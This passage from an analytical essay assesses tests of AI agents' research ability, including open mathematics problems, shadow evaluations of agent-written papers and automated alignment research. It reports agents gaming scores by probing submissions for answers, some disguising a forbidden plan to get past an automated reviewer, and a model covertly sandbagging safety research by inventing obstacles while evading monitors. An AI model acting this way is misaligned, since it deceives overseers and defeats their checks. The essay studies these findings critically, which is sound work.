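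| Average success rate, every step | 80.9% | 72.5% |
| Solved at least once, every step | 90% | 100% |

Without hints, the model solved exactly half of the algorithms both times, and its average success rate went up. The combined results of all three models support the change of tone a little more. In April, seven of the ten algorithms were solved without hints by at least one model, compared with 11 of the 20 in the revision. But the researchers had also replaced Ministral-3-14B with Gemma-4-12B, and two of April's seven had been solved only by Ministral.

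A result of one half can be described as a capacity or as a limit, and it is also imprecise. If the algorithms were a random sample from a larger class, five out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 19% to 81%, and ten out of 20 with 27% to 73%. Doubling the set narrowed the range, but not enough to rule out either conclusion.

In April, the researchers reported that even step-by-step hints fail for complicated algorithms, based mainly on the fact that no model ever solved Strassen's matrix multiplication in the main experiment. That finding did not hold in the revised version, where Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved every algorithm at least once when given all the steps. A study of Strassen's algorithm alone would have had to reverse its main result.

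The April version also distinguishes algorithms that a model can reach by incremental search from those that need a counterintuitive leap. This distinction fits the results, but the researchers drew it after seeing which algorithms the models failed to solve. There were only three algorithms that no model solved without hints. By the formula above, three failures out of three are compatible with models that would solve up to 63% of such algorithms. Testing the distinction would require sorting a new set of algorithms into the two groups before running any model on them.

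### Thousands of problems

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the three withdrawn preprints contained a sign error. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, usually with one prompt each.

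The success rate is about 9%, counting progress as success. Someone who tested the model on one of the 4,000 problems, picked at random, would have seen it fail 91% of the time. With ten problems, they would have seen no successes 38% of the time. They would have needed 31 problems for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

The HorizonMath problems in *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* give an even more lopsided result. They come from eight areas of mathematics and related sciences, and most leading models score near 0%. GPT 5.4 Pro found new solutions to three of the 113 problems, or 2.7%. A tester who tried only one random problem would have had a 97% chance of recording a failure and missing that the model could produce publishable mathematics.

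Open problems also remove several of the biases. The model can't have memorised a solution that nobody has found, and the problem statement can't reveal that a solution exists, because nobody knows whether it does. People have so far solved none of the truly open problems, which gives a rough human baseline of zero. Against that baseline, 9% is a far better result than it would be on a set of exam questions.

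A low success rate can thus still produce many discoveries if a model attempts enough problems. This matters for automated research because a company can run a model on thousands of problems at once and keep the successes, provided that checking them takes few resources, which is often true in mathematics. If each check took 3,000 GPU-hours, a 9% success rate would mean about 33,000 GPU-hours of checking per success.

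Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, takes the argument for large samples further in *Import AI 455*. He considers many benchmarks together, including tests of how well models fix real software and how long a task they can complete. He grants that each benchmark has flaws and relies on the overall trend.

Averaging across benchmarks works well against flaws that differ between them but does nothing about a flaw they share. If most benchmarks use tasks with quick, automatic scoring, then averaging a hundred of them will still overstate how well models do research that has no such scoring, and the trend will look as smooth as it would without the flaw.

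### Could a large set miss what matters?

People who favour tests on famous breakthroughs can reasonably reply that a model could solve 372 problems without having one foundational idea. It may solve only problems that known methods can handle, and a few ideas like the transformer may matter more than thousands of small results. On this view, only the single hard test measures the relevant ability.

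The first half of this reply is right. Counting solved problems gives a minor lemma the same credit as a new theory. In a set of 100 problems, 90 might be tractable and ten might need a foundational idea. A model that solved 45 of the tractable problems and none of the others would score 45%. A model that solved 41 of the tractable problems and four of the others would get the same score, though its result would be far more interesting.

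*Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, 2026) describes CoBench, an internal Anthropic test that measures how many of the company's already solved problems a model can trace to their root cause. An internal model known as Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos Preview scored 54.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

CoBench is much broader than a test on one innovation. But finding out why something went wrong is different from having a new idea, and a model could score 85% on CoBench without having one. The comparison between the two models is also slightly unfair, because Anthropic had removed the tasks that Mythos Preview could do reliably. This lowers Mythos Preview's score by design, while Model 2 can still do well on the remaining tasks.

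The second half of the reply doesn't follow. If foundational ideas are what matter, that is a reason to test more of them. If a model fails to find the transformer, the upper bound on the share of foundational ideas it would find is still 95%. If it failed on 20 such ideas, the bound would fall to 14%, and the sceptic would have a real argument. Such a set would be hard to assemble, since foundational ideas are rare and models have read about nearly all of them.

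Automated research also probably doesn't need many foundational ideas. Human research relies on very few, and most researchers never have one. A model that never had one could still greatly speed up AI development by importing and adapting what others have found. Neither results on a set of tractable problems nor a single failure can establish whether it could keep doing so for decades.

### A sounder design

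One study comes fairly close to a good design, although it tests invention rather than rediscovery. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems instead of one. Each problem was a kind of bad behaviour in a language model, such as deception or giving in to prompts that get round its safeguards. An agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and tested it on a target model, with about 30 minutes of training on one processor. As a baseline, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks.

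The best of the agents' methods beat the researchers' methods. The agents did no better when they started from the researchers' ideas, which suggests that a lack of good ideas was not limiting them on these problems.

The results call for caution because eight hours is a short time for research and all ten problems had public benchmarks to optimise against. Comparing the best agent methods with the human ones also favours the agents if they made more attempts. But Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-characterised failures, and their sample supports that conclusion.

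For a rediscovery test, the same approach could work like this:

1. The testers define a population, such as all papers from one conference that are newer than the models' training data and report a gain on a standard measure. They draw 30 at random and fix the list before running any model. If foundational ideas are of special interest, they label those papers now and report them separately.
2. They state the budget for each innovation and the score that counts as success, by whatever method the model reaches it.
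3. Human experts who haven't seen the papers get the same problem statements and the same computing budget.
4. Whenever a model fails, the testers run it again with the full solution, to find out whether it could have implemented the idea.
5. They publish the result for every innovation, including those where both the models and the experts failed.

At Owen and Bye's budget of 3,000 GPU-hours per attempt, trying each innovation once would take 90,000 GPU-hours per model. That is a lot of compute, so it makes sense to give every innovation one full-budget attempt before giving any of them a second.

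Testing a model on 30 innovations would still leave a lot of uncertainty. If it found nine, the 95% range for its true success rate would run from about 15% to 49%. The human baseline makes such a result much easier to interpret, because nine is poor if the experts find 25 but remarkable if they find two. Since the experts and the model face the same 30 problems, the testers can also look at the innovations that only one side found, which may reveal more about what the model lacks than either total.

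## Tests on whole research projects

In most of the tests so far, someone other than the model chose the problem and decided how to score the answer. An agent running a research project also has to choose its data, decide when an idea has failed and judge whether a result is worth publishing. If the gap between recognising a solution and finding one carries over from isolated problems, such an agent might see what is wrong with its own work and still be unable to fix it. Two shadow evaluations provide the closest look at this.

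### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made public. One is about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other is about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect that new data has drifted from the kind they can handle.

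The papers' authors wrote the research questions without hinting at promising approaches. Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model credits, a separate budget for GPUs and full access to the web. It could delegate work to other copies of itself. One copy acted as a referee and was given only the finished paper and the conference's review form. Claude could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. People intervened to fix a software bug, to extend the deadline from five days to six, and to ask for a more readable draft.

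The authors graded the results as they would for a conference, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). David Africa gave the personas paper a 2 and found the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen gave the tables paper a 1, objecting that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal of that kind could work.

Engineering problems did not stop the agents. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one agent repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. Before the test, nine of 11 colleagues had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

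The agents didn't lack initial ideas either. Both graders thought the agents' hypotheses resembled their own first approaches. But the personas agent settled on its first method after five hours, although it had planned to explore for about 42 hours and compare three methods. The tables agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, using small experiments and artificial data. It spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that the detector it had been asked for could not exist.

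Small experiments can easily lead an agent to discard a good idea. If one of the six approaches worked, but the agent's test had only a 20% chance of showing it, the agent would discard that approach four times out of five. Prime Intellect saw weaker agents drop good ideas in the same way on the training speedrun. But it is unclear whether any of these six would have worked, because they resembled the authors' early approaches and not necessarily the method in the finished paper.

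### Criticising a paper and improving it

The agents' own referee never accepted either paper. Kirgis and colleagues list 14 of these self-reviews. The personas paper scored 3 out of 10 in its first review, and the score in the other 13 reviews was 4.

The self-reviews also contained many of the graders' objections. Nguyen called the tables agent's conclusion a huge leap, and the self-review had pointed out that failures of "six hand-designed statistics" didn't establish it. Africa complained that the personality traits in the other paper looked hand-picked. That paper's self-review had also called them hand-picked and said they made for "the friendliest possible case".

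The agents hardly acted on this. When a review found that the evidence didn't support a claim, they usually narrowed the claim or added a caveat.

The agent could answer the objection about the six statistics by claiming only that those six had failed, which would take a few minutes and make the paper correct but dull. Or it could design a better detector and test it on data with real shifts, which would need a new idea and perhaps several days of experiments. Either reply would deal with the objection, but only the second would improve the research. Africa noticed that the agent's hypotheses became narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one.

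This is a gap between criticising a draft and improving it. After finding a fault, a model still has to come up with something new to fix it, such as a fairer dataset or a stronger experiment, and knowing the fault often gives little help with that.

Kirgis and colleagues call this a generator-verifier gap, but it differs from the gap Song and colleagues defined, which measures how much a model gains by picking out its best attempts. In this case, there was no good draft to pick.

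It is also unclear how well the referee could tell good papers from bad ones. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that both papers were bad, so a referee that rejected everything would have had a perfect record. One of the outside tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, accepted all four drafts it received, and both agents cited these acceptances in their final reports. A balanced test would also need good papers, and the human authors' own papers, in the same format, would be an obvious choice.

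The individual objections are better evidence than the verdicts, because a referee can't produce specific, correct criticisms by always rejecting. However, the last self-review of the personas paper listed 20 weaknesses, compared with seven for the Africa paper, and a longer list is more likely to overlap with an expert's. The agents also listed the most serious flaws among many minor ones and treated them all as about equally important. Part of the problem was therefore in verification, since the agents could spot faults but were poor at judging which ones mattered.

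### How much the rejections show

With only two papers, the result is weak evidence of how often agents would fail on such projects. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own approaches, which they may have preferred. Africa and Nguyen co-wrote the study, and Stephan Rabanser, a member of its core team, co-wrote the original tables paper. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate on AI that improves itself. According to the study's paper, the position held by some of the core team is that runaway self-improvement is unlikely any time soon.

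A fairer test would mix in papers that other people had written on the same questions in the same amount of time, without telling the graders which were which. That would also provide a human baseline, which the study lacks. I doubt that these two papers would do better in such a test, because some of their faults are not a matter of taste. For example, both exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which alone would have led to rejection.

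Six days is short compared with the months the original authors spent. Money did not limit the agents, which used only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000. The instructions may have limited them by requiring a paper and giving no option to report that the project had failed. This could have pushed the tables agent towards writing up a negative result.

To check whether the software around the model had caused the failure, Kirgis and colleagues gave the tables question to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own Codex program. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It found a dataset with a real shift, which the first agent had largely done without. But its experiments were still too small, it contributed nothing new, and its own reviews again rejected the drafts. One repeat can't rule out a problem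 with the software, but two quite different set-ups failed in much the same way.

Both models are now several months old, but newer ones still show some of the same weaknesses. Epoch AI (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand, as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* describes. On every task, all six models fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

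The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This is consistent with their never being satisfied in their self-reviews, because a model can give its own draft 4 out of 10 and still give a better human draft a 3. Reviewing one paper at a time would not reveal this bias. An agent with this bias may see a better approach and still keep its own.

### Agents with a score to climb

Anthropic's automated researchers had a much easier task, because a computer scored everything they tried. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The student should end up better than the teacher, even though the teacher makes mistakes. The problem stands in for a future one, in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

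The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered, calculated like the share of a speedup in the training speedrun. A method scored 0% if the student did no better than its teacher, and 100% if the student did as well as it would have with correct labels.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% of the gap in five days, with 800 hours of combined work and at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days on the same task and recovered 23% at best.

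The human figure is a weaker baseline than it sounds, because the two researchers spent their week tuning four methods from earlier papers, while the agents could try anything. The agents did far better than well-tuned existing methods, but the comparison doesn't show what people would have found if they too had spent 800 hours inventing new ones.

### How a score turns checking into finding

An agent that receives a score doesn't have to know in advance which idea is good. It makes a change, trains the model and submits the result. If the score goes up, the agent keeps the change and builds on it.

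Scoring every trial can make up for a very low success rate. Suppose a good method needs five separate improvements, and each change the agent tries has a one-in-20 chance of being the next one it needs. With a score after every trial, the agent can keep what worked, so it finds each improvement after about 20 trials and all five after about 100. If it learned only whether the complete method worked, equally good guesses would take about 20^5, or 3.2 million, trials, because it would have to get all five right at once.

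The arithmetic assumes that each improvement raises the score by itself, and by more than the noise in the measurement, which isn't always true in research. But the example shows the kind of feedback that the agents in the shadow evaluations lacked. The referee gave the tables paper 4 out of 10 in ten consecutive reviews, so the agent couldn't tell from the verdicts whether a revision had helped.

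Some of Wen and colleagues' agents used their test scores to find correct answers. Each question had two possible answers, and the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked. An agent could submit twice, changing a single answer in between, and see which version scored higher. Repeating this for every question would give a perfect score without any research. The agents did it for the five questions they were least sure of.

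They gamed the score in other ways too. Some trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the run that happened to score best. On a set of mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, and on programming problems they ran the programs to see which ones worked, so the weak teacher played no part. The researchers had predicted none of this. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as tight as about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

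A high score on its own is weak evidence of a good method, so the researchers were right to test two of the ideas on other data. Both worked on mathematics, but only the best one also worked on programming.

They then tried one of the top methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4.0, using Anthropic's own training system. This method had recovered 78% of the gap, less than the 97% recovered by another. It improved the model by half a percentage point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't draw out the model's own preferences well enough, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them. They may be right. One failed transfer doesn't mean that the methods are useless at scale, but the results on small models can't be relied on to predict how well the methods will work on larger ones.

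### Ten alignment failures

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, which covered ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, made it harder for agents to game the benchmarks. For each behaviour, agents had to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once without seeing the test questions, and the study kept a further benchmark hidden from them. For all ten behaviours, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

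When agents had only one benchmark to improve on, their gains didn't carry over beyond it. If a score doesn't cover the problem well, the agent will find a method that raises the score and does little else.

Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents still cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method to try to get a better result by chance. Others copied the format of the benchmarks into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. One of the reruns reached the top three for its behaviour, but none of the reported methods came from cheating.

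A score can also miss damage to abilities it measures imprecisely. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their test of how well it followed instructions was too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 points. The best methods lowered the result on this test for all ten behaviours, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of them. Each drop is within the margin of error, but a drop in all ten is unlikely to be due to chance, so I would treat it as real damage.

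The comparison with human researchers reflects the effect of repeated trials more than the quality of either side's ideas. Each researcher wrote a proposal, which Chen and colleagues implemented and scored. The researchers never saw a result and couldn't revise their proposals. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Even if all 150 had been equally good, chance alone would have put the top score about two and a half standard deviations above the average. The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, but Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

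The winning methods weren't especially original. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, 98% of the agents' methods followed one published approach. A model rated the human proposals and the agents' as about equally novel (36 and 39 out of 100). When the researchers made agents discard any idea that wasn't novel enough, the agents' novelty rating rose to 64 and they still scored at least as well. However, the more novel sycophancy method did worse on a separate behavioural audit.

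In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix all ten behaviours in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This result is more encouraging for real use than the April one. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the 65% score, so some of the gain may not extend beyond that audit.

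### Choosing experiments and finishing tasks

The shadow evaluations suggest that agents choose experiments badly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found the opposite on tasks with quick feedback. It separated choosing experiments from coding them. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The eight tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one GPU.

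The 24 human experts worked with the same coding agent and the same budget, and the best human attempt at each task became the baseline. The main measure is

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needed for a given score / GPU hours the model needed for the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3, so it would need about 17 hours to get as far as an expert did in 40. The 95% range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even at the low end the model would be slightly faster than the expert.

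Models are quickly getting better at reaching a good result with few experiments, but more slowly at reaching a better one. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, while their final scores, compared with the expert's, have doubled every 14.6 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn say they chose tasks that are easy to verify. The model sees a score after each submission and doesn't have to decide which problem is worth working on. On TASTE, where models judge research proposals without seeing any results, the best model did only slightly better than guessing. Models seem to judge experiments well when they soon find out whether they were right.

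Everyday research work mixes both kinds of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's researchers use coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents succeeded without human help at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

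The generation-verification gap may be part of the explanation here, since monitoring is mostly checking and writing code is producing something. But the two kinds of task probably also differ in difficulty, and it is easier to partly succeed at writing code than at noticing that a training run has failed.

The coding figure also suggests that an agent needs more than a score to succeed. Engineers can test this kind of code for speed and correct output, but the agents still failed three times out of four.

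Success falls as tasks get longer, but not very steeply. In October 2026, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If a longer task were two shorter ones in a row, with independent chances of success, the rate for the longer tasks would be about 21%. Researchers may hand over long tasks only when they expect the agent to succeed, so this pattern can't be extended to projects that take months. Both rates have risen quickly, from 23% and 13% in March.

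### Unwilling rather than unable

A model can fail at work it is able to do, but all these results count failure as inability. OpenAI (2026), in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as capabilities research, and about 10% when described as safety research. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work.

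A tester who saw only the 10% would underestimate what the model can do. Reading the logs might not help, because OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the behaviour. A better check is to describe the same task in two ways and compare the results, as OpenAI did.

This is unlikely to explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed in the shadow evaluation, since OpenAI found essentially no such gap in that model. There is no similar comparison for Claude Opus 4.8. That model may have been reluctant to work on the personas question, which touches on AI safety, but it did equally poor work on tables of data, which give little reason for ethical doubts.

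Open refusals are easier to deal with. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight TasteVal tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn counted this as missing data instead of failure. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately restricted its abilities in frontier AI research. The same restriction may have contributed to Fable 5's failure in Owen and Bye's test, depending on what access they had, although the model came first in Prime Intellect's test.

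### Whether the score explains the contrast

Something about the tasks or the set-up must explain why some agents succeeded and others didn't, because the successful agents were not better models. Both the shadow evaluations and the study of ten alignment failures used Claude Opus 4.8, and Wen and colleagues used its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

A score is the most plausible candidate, because an agent with a reliable score can avoid most of the judgements that the agents in the shadow evaluations made badly. Those agents dropped promising ideas after weak tests, couldn't tell serious faults from minor ones and didn't know whether a new draft was better than the last.

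The tables question could have been scored too, by counting how often a detector notices a real shift in the data and how often it raises a false alarm. But nobody gave the agent a good dataset for this, so it made its own, mostly from artificial shifts, and the result was misleading.

In the study of alignment failures, people had already chosen what to measure and on which data, so the agents that succeeded didn't have to. People read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it, and they used several benchmarks for each behaviour so that the agents couldn't succeed by fitting just one. Making these choices is a large part of research, and the agents that failed did it badly.

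The two groups also had to meet different standards. An automated researcher succeeded if its method beat an untrained model or a human proposal. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to satisfy experts who had worked on the question for months and wanted something new. A variation on a published method can meet the first standard, but Nguyen marked the tables paper down for adding so little to earlier work.

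Wen and colleagues, who are optimistic about automated research, and Kapoor and Narayanan, who are more sceptical, largely agree on what is now difficult. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. Kapoor and Narayanan expect faster progress on narrow tasks with clear scores, but not the explosive progress some people predict. They disagree about how much research can be turned into problems with a score. If agents do half of all research work a hundred times faster and the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole goes only about twice as fast, compared with about 17 times as fast if they can do 95% of the work at that speed.

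A direct test would be to give Opus 4.8 the tables question again with a well-chosen collection of real data and a hidden test set, leaving everything else the same. If the authors then accepted the paper, the missing score would have been the main obstacle. If the agent built a good detector and they still rejected the paper, the agent would be lacking a sense of what is worth finding out. It would be just as useful to run the reverse experiment, asking the agents to reduce sycophancy without giving them any benchmarks and seeing what they decide to measure.
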